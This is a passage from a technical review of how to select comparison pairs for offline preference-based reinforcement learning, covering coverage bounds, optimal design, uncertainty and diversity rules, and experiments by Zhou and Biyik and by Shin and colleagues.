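An accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a good policy. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) connects the two by bounding how far the learned policy can fall short of any target policy, such as the best one. The paper takes $N$ labelled pairs as given rather than selecting them, and assumes they were drawn independently from fixed distributions.

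Their algorithm, FREEHAND, first keeps every reward function that explains the labels nearly as well as the best-fitting one. For each possible policy, it then finds the remaining reward function that is least favourable to it, and it picks the policy that does best under this pessimistic judgment. Because comparisons determine only differences, FREEHAND scores every policy relative to a reference, usually the recorded behaviour. With high probability,

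$$
J(\pi_{\text{target}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{c\,C^2\kappa^2\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}},
$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected true reward, $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, $c$ is a constant, and $\log\mathcal N$ measures how rich the class of reward functions is (roughly $d$ for linear rewards). Halving the shortfall takes four times as many labels.

The number $C$ is the coverage coefficient. Let $e_r(\tau_0,\tau_1)$ be the amount by which a candidate reward function $r$ underestimates the advantage of trajectory $\tau_0$ over trajectory $\tau_1$. Then

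$$
C = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_r \frac{\mathbb E_{\tau_0\sim\text{target},\,\tau_1\sim\text{reference}}\,[e_r(\tau_0,\tau_1)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{labelled pairs}}\,[e_r(\tau_0,\tau_1)^2]}}\right\}.
$$

$C$ is large if some reward function is nearly correct on the labelled pairs but scores the target policy far too low. It is zero if the target matches the reference, so the learned policy should do at least as well as the recorded behaviour. The data only has to cover the target, not every possible behaviour.

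For linear rewards, the matching coefficient is $C = \sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}$, where $\Sigma = V/N$ and $z$ is the average feature difference between the target and the reference. $C^2$ has the same form as the variance formula, but the policy determines the direction $z$. If the target policy differs from the recorded behaviour only in the rare feature of the 90-to-10 pool, $C^2$ is 10 with random selection and 2 with the balanced choice, so random selection needs five times as many labels for the same guarantee. If the target differs only in the common feature, $C^2$ is 1.1 with random selection and 2 with the balanced choice, so the balanced choice needs 1.8 times as many labels.

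$z$ depends on the best policy, which is unknown before labelling. A D-optimal design is useful even without knowing $z$, because the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem guarantees that every pair in the pool then has $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x \le d$. The same limit holds for any average of such pairs, so if $z$ is an average of feature differences found in the recordings, $C$ can't exceed $\sqrt d$, whichever policy is best. Random selection has no such limit. Compared with random selection, a D-optimal design therefore does slightly worse if common features determine the best policy and much better if a rare one does.

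The bound is far too loose to predict how many labels a project will need. The number of labels in the bound is proportional to $\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is one divided by the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve, so it grows quickly if some answers are nearly certain. When trajectory rewards span a range of 1, $\kappa^2$ is about 26, but it is about 490 for a range of 3 and over 160,000 for a range of 6. The bound is more useful for comparing selection rules, since $\kappa$ is the same for all of them.

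#### Covering every step isn't enough

Ordinary offline reinforcement learning needs data that covers the individual steps a good policy takes. Zhan and colleagues prove that this coverage isn't enough when people compare whole trajectories. Suppose every recording passes two junctions and turns left at one and right at the other, and each turn at each junction appears in half the recordings. Let $a$ be the advantage of left over right at the first junction and $b$ the same at the second. Comparing left-right with right-left reveals $a-b$. But turning left twice beats turning right twice only if $a+b$ is positive, and labels on these recordings can't determine whether it is, no matter how many are collected.

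If segments are short enough that each clip shows a single junction, annotators can directly compare turning left with turning right there. Segment length therefore affects coverage before anyone selects a pair. The theory favours short segments, although annotators may need longer clips to see what the robot is doing.

The mismatch between the target policy and the recorded behaviour can grow exponentially with trajectory length. If the target policy is twice as likely as the recorded behaviour to take the right action at each of 20 steps, it is about a million times as likely to produce the whole trajectory. Zhan and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of labels must grow with this ratio. Their worst case allows very flexible reward functions, and $C$ can be much smaller for a restricted class, such as linear rewards.

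FREEHAND's planning step is also computationally hard in general. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes an algorithm that is practical to run and has a guarantee under the same kind of trajectory coverage.

### Uniform and uncertainty sampling

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, brought the selection rule into this analysis. They studied OPRL with uniform sampling and with uncertainty sampling, which picks the pair on which the plausible reward functions disagree most about the probability of the answer. In both cases, the policy's shortfall is at most

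$$
\varepsilon_T + 2\alpha\kappa\, C_R\sqrt{\frac{c_R\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}},
$$

where $C_R$ is a version of the coverage coefficient, $c_R$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ is 1 for uniform sampling and at most 1 for uncertainty sampling.

The term $\varepsilon_T$ comes from learning how the environment works from a fixed dataset, and labels can't reduce it. If the aim is to come within 20 points of the best policy, an $\varepsilon_T$ of 10 leaves 10 points for errors in the reward. An $\varepsilon_T$ of 15 leaves only 5, and meeting that tighter limit takes four times as many labels. A better dataset can therefore save more labels than a better selection rule.

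In Pace and colleagues' proof, $\alpha$ is the average disagreement over random pairs divided by the average disagreement over the selected pairs. The number of labels grows with $\alpha^2$, so an $\alpha$ of one half would require a quarter as many labels as an $\alpha$ of 1. They conclude that uncertainty sampling needs fewer labels than uniform sampling when $\alpha$ is below 1, but can do no better in harder problems, where $\alpha$ equals 1. They don't estimate $\alpha$, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any particular saving.

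Two steps of the proof also need more support. The proof uses a result for labelled pairs drawn independently, but uncertainty sampling chooses each pair based on the earlier answers. The proof also assumes that the selected pairs have at least average disagreement. That is true when they are selected, but the bound concerns disagreement after all the labels have been collected, when the labelled pairs may be the ones the reward model predicts best.

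A D-optimal design with linear rewards avoids both difficulties. It can be fixed before the first answer arrives, so the answers stay independent. After labelling, no pair in the pool has a larger variance than the average labelled pair, which is the inequality the proof requires. Nobody has established either point for neural networks. The bound also suggests that uncertainty sampling never needs more labels than uniform sampling, yet Christiano and colleagues found that selecting pairs by ensemble disagreement sometimes made performance worse. Their ensemble only roughly approximated the complete set of plausible reward functions that the theorem requires.

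Both OPRL rules also use labels to learn the reward function in general, so $C_R$ stays in the bound and can be very large. Pace and colleagues' alternative, Sim-OPRL, removes $C_R$ from the bound by querying trajectories simulated in a learned model of the environment. Yang and colleagues use only recorded trajectories and select them by disagreement about their long-run value.

### Diversity rules for neural networks

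A neural network has no fixed list of features. The closest substitute for $\phi$ is the sum of its last hidden layer's activations over a segment. The reward is linear in these activations, so all the formulas above apply as long as the earlier layers don't change. With 256 activations and 20 labels, $V$ has no inverse, because 20 differences can't span 256 directions. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix makes $V$ invertible, but that added term then determines the variance in most directions.

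Simpler rules dispense with the matrix and just spread the labels out. Each pair becomes a point in some space, usually its difference in learned features, and the rule chooses points that lie far apart:

- Clustering groups similar pairs and takes one from the middle of each group. Common kinds of pair no longer dominate, and in the 90-to-10 pool two clusters would give the balanced choice.
- k-centre selection repeatedly adds the pair that is farthest from all those already chosen. This leaves no region of the pool far from a label, but it also picks out freak recordings, such as one with a faulty sensor.
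- Determinantal sampling draws a whole batch with probability proportional to the determinant of its table of similarities. For two pairs with a similarity of 0.9 the determinant is 0.19, and for two unrelated pairs it is 1, so the unrelated ones are about five times as likely to appear together. For a batch of $d$ pairs with inner products as similarities, this determinant equals $\det V$, which makes the method a randomised form of D-optimal design.

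None of these rules accounts for whether the reward model can already predict a pair's label. In practice, researchers therefore combine a diversity rule with an uncertainty score, often by taking the most uncertain pairs and then removing those that are too similar to each other.

*DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a setting in which the policy keeps producing new recordings. Its method favours trajectories that the current policy would be likely to produce, cuts them into segments and pairs these at random. It discards every pair on which all the reward networks predict the same preferred segment, and ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability. To remove redundant pairs, it then subtracts one segment's predicted rewards from the other's at each step and runs k-means clustering on the resulting sequences. Annotators see the pair closest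 to the centre of each cluster. The number of clusters adapts to the data, so a repetitive batch leaves fewer pairs to label.

Feng and colleagues chose predicted rewards because trajectories can look very different and still be about equally good. Clustering by state could fill a batch with many different ways of failing. They concede that predicted rewards may hide some features, which is most worrying early on. A reward model that hasn't yet learned that falling is bad may give a fall and a stumble the same rewards, and the filter would then discard a comparison that could teach it the difference. The order of the segments also matters, because swapping them reverses the sign of every number in the sequence, and k-means then treats the same pair as two distant points. The matrix $xx^\top$ is the same in either order.

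On six of seven simulated control tasks with scripted labels, DUO beat or matched five other methods, and removing any of its parts made it worse. When the scripted labels included random mistakes, it fell slightly behind QPA, which selects recent trajectories. These results only partly carry over to a fixed dataset. DUO's filter reduced the number of queries per round, which spread the same number of labels over more of the training, so later labels concerned better behaviour. When Feng and colleagues gave the other methods a similarly long schedule on one task, all of them improved, though DUO stayed ahead. With a fixed dataset, spreading out the labels allows the reward model to be retrained more often but doesn't produce new behaviour to label.

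Mukherjee and colleagues compared clustering directly with optimal design, and clustering did worse, but they tested a weak version of it. It represented each question by the average of its answers' features, although a comparison depends on the difference between those features. On the Anthropic data, it also drew all its questions from six cluster centres. Six pairs supply at most six feature differences, which can't determine 36 weights. Uniform sampling did better than clustering there, as one would expect when clustering repeats the same six questions.

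### When the assumptions fail

The guarantees for optimal design rely on features that are known before labelling. Mukherjee and colleagues could use embeddings from a pretrained language model, but a reward network for a robot usually learns its features from the preference labels themselves. A design based on the first 20 labels chooses later pairs to cover the features the network has learned so far. If the network hasn't yet learned the feature that separates a good walk from a bad one, the design will cover that feature only by chance. Random selection doesn't use the features, so a missing one doesn't affect which pairs it selects.

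The theorems also assume that the model can represent the true reward. If it can, the choice of pairs affects only how quickly the estimate approaches the truth, but if it can't, the choice can also affect what the estimate converges to and whether anyone notices the problem. Suppose annotators most like a walking speed of 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 and dislike other speeds in proportion to their distance from 7, but the design assumes that reward is linear in speed. The D-optimal design compares 0 with 10 every time, because no other pair differs as much. Annotators prefer 10, so every label agrees with the linear model, and the policy learns to run as fast as it can. If the recorded speeds are evenly spread, annotators prefer the slower clip in about 18% of random pairs. Those labels would reveal the error, and a neural network could learn the peak from them.

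Finally, the theorems assume that the Bradley-Terry model correctly describes how often people err, so the error rate depends only on the difference in reward. Real annotators may find some differences harder to see than others. If they mislabeled 30% of the rare pairs in the 90-to-10 example, regardless of the reward, ten of those labels would carry about as much information as 1.6 clean ones.

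## Experiments with simulated labels that measure the reward model

The theory leaves open how much active selection helps a neural network. Scripted labels make this easier to measure. A program that knows the true reward can label any number of pairs, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times while changing only the selection rule. Zhou and Biyik ran the most controlled comparison of this kind, testing five ways of representing a reward model's uncertainty, each with active and with random selection. Active selection clearly helped the ensemble, the most common of the five, but it added little or nothing to the two methods that learned best.

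### Twelve tasks and 68 labels

The tasks come from D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour for offline reinforcement learning. They involve three simulated legged robots, a simulated hand that twirls a pen, and a ball in a maze. For each task, Zhou and Biyik drew a query pool of 150,000 pairs of 50-step segments and set aside 3,000 more pairs for testing. They started every run with 8 labelled pairs, added 60 more one at a time, and repeated the run with 12 random seeds.

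The scripted labels contained errors because the program drew each answer from the Bradley-Terry model, with $\beta = 7$, using the segments' normalised true returns. A difference of 0.1 in normalised return gives the better segment a 67% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 0.3 gives it 89%. Zhou and Biyik estimate that roughly 5 to 15% of the labels were wrong, depending on the task, although another passage in their paper gives 5 to 10%. The errors are mainly on pairs with nearly equal returns, as the reward model assumes, so the experiment doesn't test how well the methods handle other kinds of error.

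Zhou and Biyik measured the log-likelihood of the test answers after every new label. They summarised each run by the normalised area under the resulting curve, which is higher when the model learns quickly and when the final model is good. If the normalisation divides by the length of the run, the area is the average log-likelihood over the run. An increase of 0.12 then means that the probability the model typically assigns to the recorded answer rises by about 13%, for example from 60% to 68%.

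### What active selection added

The main comparison used information gain to choose the pairs:

| Method | Active minus random | Lower 95% bound | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 | 0.10 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |
| Kalman filter | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | -0.02 | -0.05 | 0.825 |

The ensemble's gain is large and hard to explain by chance. Last-layer sampling gained much less, but consistently. The evidence for the Laplace approximation is weaker, because its p-value is slightly above 0.01, a strict threshold for five separate tests. Zhou and Biyik conclude that active selection performed on par with random selection for the Kalman filter, their own method. Dropout did slightly worse with active selection, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

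Elsewhere, the paper states that with information gain, the active variants of all the methods outperformed the random ones. Its table contradicts this for dropout and only weakly supports it for the filter. The main text's statement that every active variant did at least as well as its random counterpart is closer to the results.

The p-values reflect variation between runs, so a low p-value means that the difference would probably recur with new random seeds on the same 12 tasks, several of which use the same robot. It is much weaker evidence that active selection would help on a different dataset.

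### The model mattered more than the questions

Zhou and Biyik also compared the methods with each other, using active selection for all of them. The filter's area was 0.01 higher than that of last-layer sampling, 0.05 higher than the ensemble's, 0.21 higher than the Laplace approximation's and 0.25 higher than dropout's. Combining these differences with the ones above puts all ten variants on one scale, with the active Kalman filter at zero:

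| Method | Active selection | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 0 | -0.01 |
| Last-layer sampling | -0.01 | -0.04 |
| Ensemble | -0.05 | -0.17 |
| Laplace approximation | -0.21 | -0.25 |
| Dropout | -0.25 | -0.23 |

In this experiment, the choice of model made more difference than the choice of pairs. Compared with an ensemble with random pairs, the ensemble with active pairs gains 0.12, while the filter with random pairs gains 0.16. The filter with random pairs therefore beats the ensemble with active pairs by about 0.04, or between 0.03 and 0.05 allowing for rounding.

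Part of the filter's lead comes from a better start. Zhou and Biyik note that its log-likelihood was often much higher than the other methods' before they began selecting pairs. They suspect that the other methods had overfitted the 8 starting labels, whereas the filter uses those labels only to find its subspace and then begins from a neutral belief. The area under the curve includes any such early lead. If the ensemble began 0.3 behind and caught up steadily over the first 20 labels, that alone would lower its area by 0.05, the whole gap between the two active variants. An ensemble with stronger protection against overfitting might close much of that gap.

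Two tests make other explanations for the filter's advantage less likely. The filter drew 100 reward models from its posterior, while the ensemble had only five networks, but the filter still performed better when every method used five reward models. It also performed better when Zhou and Biyik removed the starting labels.

Tuning is a bigger concern in practice. Zhou and Biyik searched over the filter's noise settings and found that its performance was sensitive to all of them. With a very broad initial belief and a small allowance for label noise, the log-likelihood rose for a few queries and then fell steadily. They could detect this because they had scripted labels for thousands of test pairs. Someone with 68 human labels has no such test set and may not find settings that work as well.

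The choice of measure also affects the ranking. On one walking task, run with three seeds, the active ensemble had the best Brier score and the filter came second. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the recorded answer. Log-likelihood penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. When the probability given to the recorded answer falls from 10% to 1%, the log-likelihood penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, but the squared error rises only from 0.81 to 0.98. The ensemble's lower log-likelihood may therefore come partly from a few overconfident predictions. Shrinking all its rewards by the same factor would make those predictions less confident without changing which policy is best.

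#### Why the ensemble gained most

One explanation is that the filter was already close to the best possible score, so better questions couldn't improve it much. In a separate test with three seeds, its final log-likelihood was between -0.22 and -0.29, however many models it drew. If 10% of the test labels were wrong, even the true reward function would score only between -0.14 (if all the errors came from exact ties) and -0.33 (if every pair had the same 10% chance of an error).

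Dropout had plenty of room to improve but no reliable way to identify the useful pairs. In the same test, it finished below -0.69 in four of seven settings, which is worse than predicting 50% for every pair. Active selection depends on the model's own uncertainty estimates, and those of a model this poor are unlikely to show where its mistakes are.

The ensemble of five networks fell between these extremes, finishing at -0.52, well above a coin toss but far below the filter. It therefore had room to improve and some useful information about where to do so. Most larger ensembles did little better, and only those with 100 or more networks finished above -0.4. If this explanation is right, a gain over random selection may partly show that the reward model was using its labels poorly. Fitting the same labels better could then make active selection unnecessary.

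### The gain depends on the score

Zhou and Biyik repeated the comparison with disagreement and with the entropy score. The filter and last-layer sampling again learned best overall, but neither gained from active selection. Across all the methods, information gain worked best, followed by disagreement and then entropy. This order is expected if the pool contains many near-ties, because the entropy score is high for near-ties and vote counting treats weak and strong splits the same.

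Results differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. When it used disagreement, the active filter matched or beat the other methods on most tasks but did very badly on two, a pen-twirling dataset recorded by a human operator and a large maze. Zhou and Biyik attribute its poor average result to these two outliers. For a project with a single dataset, the risk of such a failure may matter more than the average gain, particularly since random selection doesn't carry that risk.

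Seeking information can also concentrate the labels on erratic behaviour. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, an information-seeking rule chose a disproportionate number of answers from small, older language models. The newer models scored almost perfectly every time, so their scores were fairly certain, while the older ones often failed but occasionally answered well. The same could happen in an offline dataset that mixes recordings from skilled and unskilled policies. Labelling the unskilled recordings would improve predictions across the pool, but leave fewer labels for distinguishing good behaviour from very good.

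### Images and real robots

In Zhou and Biyik's test on crowd labels, no method gained from active selection. They also tried two harder kinds of data. The first used rendered images instead of the robot's numerical state on three simulated tasks. A network pretrained on photographs converted each image into 512 numbers, and a smaller network turned these into a reward. The filter tracked uncertainty only in the smaller network.

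This model needed 150 starting labels instead of 8. The filter performed about as well as the ensemble, and dropout did worse. The effect of active selection varied between the three tasks. Zhou and Biyik describe the filter's overall improvement over random selection as promising, but they used only five seeds and report no significance test. Because of the computation required, they also left out the Laplace approximation and last-layer sampling, which was the filter's closest competitor in the main experiment.

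The second test used SOAR recordings of five real robot arms doing jobs such as putting a block into a bowl. SOAR marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Every query paired a successful attempt with a failed one, and the scripted label favoured the success. The filter and last-layer sampling again performed best, averaged over three tasks and 12 seeds.

This shows that the methods can learn from real movements, but it provides little evidence about selecting pairs. Building such a pool requires knowing which attempts succeeded, which already determines every label. In a pool built without outcome labels, many pairs would contain two failures or two successes. Zhou and Biyik had to leave out many of SOAR's tasks because they had too few recordings or far more failures than successes. If 90% of the attempts at a task fail, 81% of random pairs contain two failures. Avoiding such pairs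 could be one of the main benefits of active selection, but the test removes them before selection begins.

The reward model's inputs were also limited to the gripper's position, its rotation and whether it was open or closed. They included no direct information about the block or the bowl, so the model could identify success only from the arm's movement.

### Other tests on fixed pools

Most other recent comparisons come from language model research, where the pool is often a fixed set of questions, each with two candidate answers, and a pretrained network computes the features.

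Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Active Reward Modeling*, argue that a good set of comparisons should explore many different features while favouring pairs with a moderate difference in reward. The information formula from the theory section explains the second part. Take pairs that differ in the same features but by different amounts, so that their reward differences $\Delta$ vary. The information in a label is then proportional to

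$$
P(1-P)\,\Delta^2 .
$$

This is 0.06 for a difference of 0.5. It peaks at 0.44 for a difference of about 2.4, where the better answer wins 92% of the time, and falls to 0.09 for a difference of 6.

An earlier version of the paper, *Reviving The Classics* (2025), compares selection methods across several datasets and base models. It reports strong and stable results from applying classical experimental design to the last layer of the reward network. Last-layer sampling also performed well in Zhou and Biyik's experiments, but it uses the last layer to represent uncertainty, whereas experimental design uses it to spread the labels across features.

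Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, focus on accuracy instead of log-likelihood. They point out that D-optimal design looks only at how uncertain a reward difference is, and ignores whether that uncertainty could change the predicted winner. Suppose the plausible differences for one pair range from 1 to 5, and for another from -0.5 to 0.7. The first range is much wider, but its winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule therefore selects the pair with the largest value of

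$$
w - |\hat\Delta|,
$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated reward difference and $w$ is half the width of the plausible range. The first pair scores $2 - 3 = -1$ and the second scores $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$, so the rule asks about the second.

Zhao and Jun prove that the saving can be large in an extreme case. Suppose each of $d$ pairs tests a different feature, and the true reward difference is 1 for all but one of them, where it is a small number $\varepsilon$. A rule that reduces the largest uncertainty needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels to get every winner right, because it divides its labels evenly among the pairs. The greedy rule needs on the order of $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 36 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 3,600 labels against 136, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They also report that their methods consistently improved on existing ones in experiments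 on real preference datasets and synthetic data.

But about 100 of those 136 labels go to a pair that annotators would decide 52.5% to 47.5%. This pair counts as much as any other toward accuracy, but a policy would lose very little if the reward model ranked it wrongly. The proof also assumes that the pool contains no exact ties. If it contained any, the rule would eventually use all its labels on them, because a tied pair's score stays positive while every other pair's score falls below zero. Many pairs in an offline dataset are close to tied, so a rule that works well for accuracy could waste many of its labels on them. Zhao and Jun leave open how a more accurate reward model affects the system trained on it.

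Active selection has also worked on a much larger scale. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) is about a model that grades the individual steps of a solution, so it needs labels on steps instead of preferences between pairs. From a pool of over a million examples, the researchers compared 256,000 that their uncertainty rule had kept with 256,000 drawn at random. They continued training the same model on each set. The model did consistently better with the actively selected data on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in reasoning. The sets were the same size, so the comparison is fair, but it involves hundreds of thousands of labels, whereas preference learning for robots usually has tens or thousands.

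*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion about active selection for language models that keep producing new answers during training. It compares random selection with a two-stage rule that selects uncertain pairs and then filters them by their difference in reward, under the same label budget. The paper suggests that active selection may add little when the pretrained model is strong and the candidate answers are already varied and relevant. This result carries over only partly to a fixed pool of recordings, which is often neither varied nor relevant and may contain thousands of near-identical segments.

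### Better predictions, similar policies

To train policies on the learned rewards, Zhou and Biyik relabelled each dataset with the average prediction of the sampled reward models and ran implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm, with five seeds per task. The policies reached similar returns even though the methods' areas differed by up to 0.25, so they don't claim that their more accurate reward models produce better policies.

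A small experiment in control shows that careful selection can improve behaviour when the controller depends more directly on the learned function. In *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026) used comparisons to teach a controller to bring three masses connected by springs to rest. At every step, the controller uses a known model of the masses to find the actions that score best under the learned function. It has no recorded actions to rely on, so errors in that function affect its behaviour immediately.

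The pool held 280 pairs, and the scripted labels had no errors. The selection rule scored each pair by multiplying the model's uncertainty by a measure of diversity. This measure was the distance from the pair to the nearest labelled pair plus the distance between the pair's two trajectories. The second distance makes the rule less likely to choose ties between almost identical trajectories. Combining the two distances generally worked better than using either alone.

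This rule started with 20 labelled pairs, added 20 more, and produced a better controller than random selection. The masses took 8.5 steps on average to settle, compared with 8.9 for a controller trained on all 300 labels. However, El Hasnaouy and colleagues report the spread of results over different starting positions, not over repeated random draws of the pairs, so an unlucky draw could explain part of the advantage over random selection. In each round, they fitted the function twice and kept the version whose controller settled the masses faster in a test. They acknowledge that in practice this would require asking a person to compare the two controllers, which adds one query per round to the 20 they counted.

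## Experiments with simulated labels that measure the policy

Careful selection helped the mass-and-spring controller partly because it had no recordings to imitate. Policies trained on an offline dataset can imitate its recordings, which makes their returns harder to interpret. If a policy can earn a high return just by copying the dataset, that return is weak evidence about the quality of the reward function, and even weaker evidence about the choice of pairs used to learn it.

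### Tasks where the reward makes little difference

Shin and colleagues tested for this problem before comparing selection rules. For 17 D4RL tasks, they used four offline algorithms to train policies on three versions of each dataset. One version had the true reward, one had zero reward at every step, and one had the dataset's average reward at every step. They also measured the return of a policy that acts at random.

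On many tasks, the true reward hardly helped. With advantage-weighted regression (AWR), a policy for the simulated one-legged robot Hopper had a return of 1,152 when trained on the true reward and 1,193 when trained on a constant reward. On a medium-quality HalfCheetah dataset, the returns were 4,096 with the true reward and 3,984 with the constant.

AWR's training rule explains why. The algorithm imitates each recorded action $a$ in state $s$ with weight

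$$
\exp\!\left(\frac{R(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\right),
$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the return that followed the action, $V(s)$ is the average return from that state, and $\beta$ here sets how strongly AWR favours better actions. If every reward is zero, $R$ and $V$ are both zero and every action has a weight of 1. AWR then copies the recordings without regard to quality, which researchers call behavioural cloning. The other three algorithms also keep the policy close to the recordings.

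To decide which tasks were suitable for testing, Shin and colleagues calculated how much is lost by not knowing the reward:

$$
\text{loss} = \frac{\max(J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{best}},\, 0)}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{worst}}}.
$$

$J_{\text{true}}$ is the return with the true reward. $J_{\text{best}}$ and $J_{\text{worst}}$ are the best and worst returns among the zero-reward policy, the constant-reward policy and the random one. They set the threshold at 20% and used AWR's results to choose the tasks. Applying the same formula to their results for all four algorithms gives quite different answers:

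| Task | AWR | BCQ | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 87% | 81% | 32% | 75% |
| Medium maze | 86% | 74% | 0% | 71% |
| Merging traffic | 58% | 94% | 0% | 37% |
| HalfCheetah, random recordings | 20% | under 1% | under 1% | 96% |
| HalfCheetah, replay recordings | 5% | 6% | 14% | 73% |

Only the small maze clearly passes the test with every algorithm. In the medium maze and the traffic task, BEAR's policy did worse than acting at random even when trained with the true reward, so better labels were very unlikely to help. The HalfCheetah replay dataset fails with AWR but passes easily with CQL. Whether a task can reveal differences between selection rules therefore depends on both the dataset and the algorithm that trains the policy.

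A low loss also doesn't always mean that the recordings are good enough to copy. On expert recordings of HalfCheetah, AWR reached 468 with the true reward and 511 with a constant one, while BEAR reached about 11,300 with either. The reward made little difference in either case, but AWR's policies were poor.

Shin and colleagues compared selection rules on the first four tasks in the table, all of which passed with AWR. They added a fifth task, in which a robot arm operates objects in a kitchen. Its reported loss is 25%, but its printed scores, 0.3 with both the true reward and zero reward, are too coarse to confirm that figure.

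### OPRL against random pairs

For the main comparison, the scripted labels always favoured the segment with the higher true return. Shin and colleagues trained the policies with AWR and averaged three runs. In their results, 100 is the return of a policy trained on the true reward, and 0 is that of a random policy:

| Task | Random selection | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
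|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| HalfCheetah, random recordings | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

Ensemble disagreement beat random selection on four of the five tasks. Shin and colleagues write in their discussion that it did so on all five, but random selection scored 21 points higher on the traffic task. Information gain had the highest average, but only because of the kitchen task. On the other four tasks, it averaged 88, compared with 89 for random selection. Dropout did worse than random selection on nearly every task, which fits its poor results in Zhou and Biyik's tests.

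Scores above 100 are possible because a learned reward can be easier to learn from than the true one. For example, a learned reward can increase as the robot makes progress on a task, even if the true reward is given only when the robot completes it.

The lead over random selection is less certain than these averages suggest. Shin and colleagues also report a summary score that gives two-thirds of the weight to the middle of the three runs. By this measure, disagreement's lead shrinks from 15 points to 7 in the small maze, from 15 to 1 in the medium maze and from 18 to 2 on HalfCheetah, although it grows in the kitchen. Random selection's scores rise from 78 to 90 and from 72 to 91 in the two mazes, so a single bad run probably pulled down each average. Active selection may have helped mainly by avoiding unlucky draws, but three runs can't show how often such draws occur.

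The normalised scale also exaggerates the HalfCheetah result. A score of 113.7 corresponds to a return of about 52, and 96.1 to about -1, whereas CQL reached a return of 3,141 on the same recordings with the true reward. The difference between the two selection rules was therefore small, and both produced policies that barely moved forward.

When Shin and colleagues trained the policies with CQL instead, the ranking changed. Disagreement scored lower than random selection in both mazes, with 54.8 against 87.0 in the small one and 33.1 against 41.1 in the medium one. Information gain scored 100.4 and 115.4. Shin and colleagues suggest that selection rules interact with policy training in complex ways. With so few runs, some of the reversal could also be chance. Either way, the results don't support recommending disagreement over information gain in general.

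Shin and colleagues also tested disagreement on 11 tasks that failed their check. It beat random selection on ten of them, though those wins add little evidence. The largest was on the expert HalfCheetah recordings, where disagreement scored 176 and random selection 104, but a constant reward had also beaten the true reward there.

Another way to avoid the problem is to set a goal that the recordings don't already achieve. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random trajectories of a cart with a pole, each 200 steps long. The pole stayed balanced with the cart in view for 23 steps on average. After preference learning, the policy kept it balanced and in view for 111 steps. A second policy learned to keep the pole spinning counter-clockwise for 190 steps, compared with 72 in the recordings. Copying could not have produced these policies, so the learned reward must have mattered. But the tests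 didn't include random selection, so they don't show whether the choice of pairs mattered.

### When better predictions give worse policies

The traffic task shows how far the two yardsticks can diverge. Shin and colleagues measured each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs after ten rounds of labelling, the same point at which they trained the policies:

| Selection rule | Held-out accuracy | Policy score |
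|---|---|---|
| Dropout, information gain | 89.3% | 84.2 |
| Dropout, disagreement | 88.4% | 86.2 |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 88.1% | 89.0 |
| Ensemble, information gain | 86.1% | 92.1 |
| Random selection | 84.1% | 110.1 |

On this task, more accurate reward models produced worse policies. The exact reversal is partly luck, since most of these gaps are small and the other tasks don't show one. But the medium maze has a similar mismatch. Reward models trained on pairs chosen by each of the four active rules predicted held-out preferences 7 to 14 percentage points more accurately than those trained on randomly selected pairs, yet only ensemble disagreement produced a better policy than random selection.

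An example from Yang and colleagues shows how a label can improve reward predictions without improving the policy. Suppose a robot can choose among four actions. The first two end the episode immediately, each with an unknown reward between -1 and 1. The other two give a known reward of 0 but lead to a state from which the robot can collect, say, 10 more. The reward models' predictions differ only for the first two actions, so choosing pairs by uncertainty means asking the annotator to compare those two. The answer would improve accuracy on any test set that contains such pairs. But the best policy never takes either action, because even a reward of 1 is worse than 10.

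*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for policies that continue to act in the environment. Queries that improve the reward model overall may involve behaviour far from the current policy's, so the answers barely affect its training. The paper's method, QPA, therefore draws its clips from the policy's most recent trajectories.

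The diagnosis also applies to a fixed dataset, but the remedy isn't available because there are no recent trajectories to draw from. The nearest substitute is to favour recorded segments that the current policy would be likely to produce. This is risky when there are few labels. If the reward model wrongly scores the best route through a maze as bad, the policy will avoid that route, and the selection rule will stop choosing segments that follow it. In the online setting, annotators would at least see the policy taking a poor route and mark it down. A selection rule for a fixed dataset needs to account for every policy that could still turn out to be the best, not just the current one.

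### OPRIDE: disagreement about long-run value

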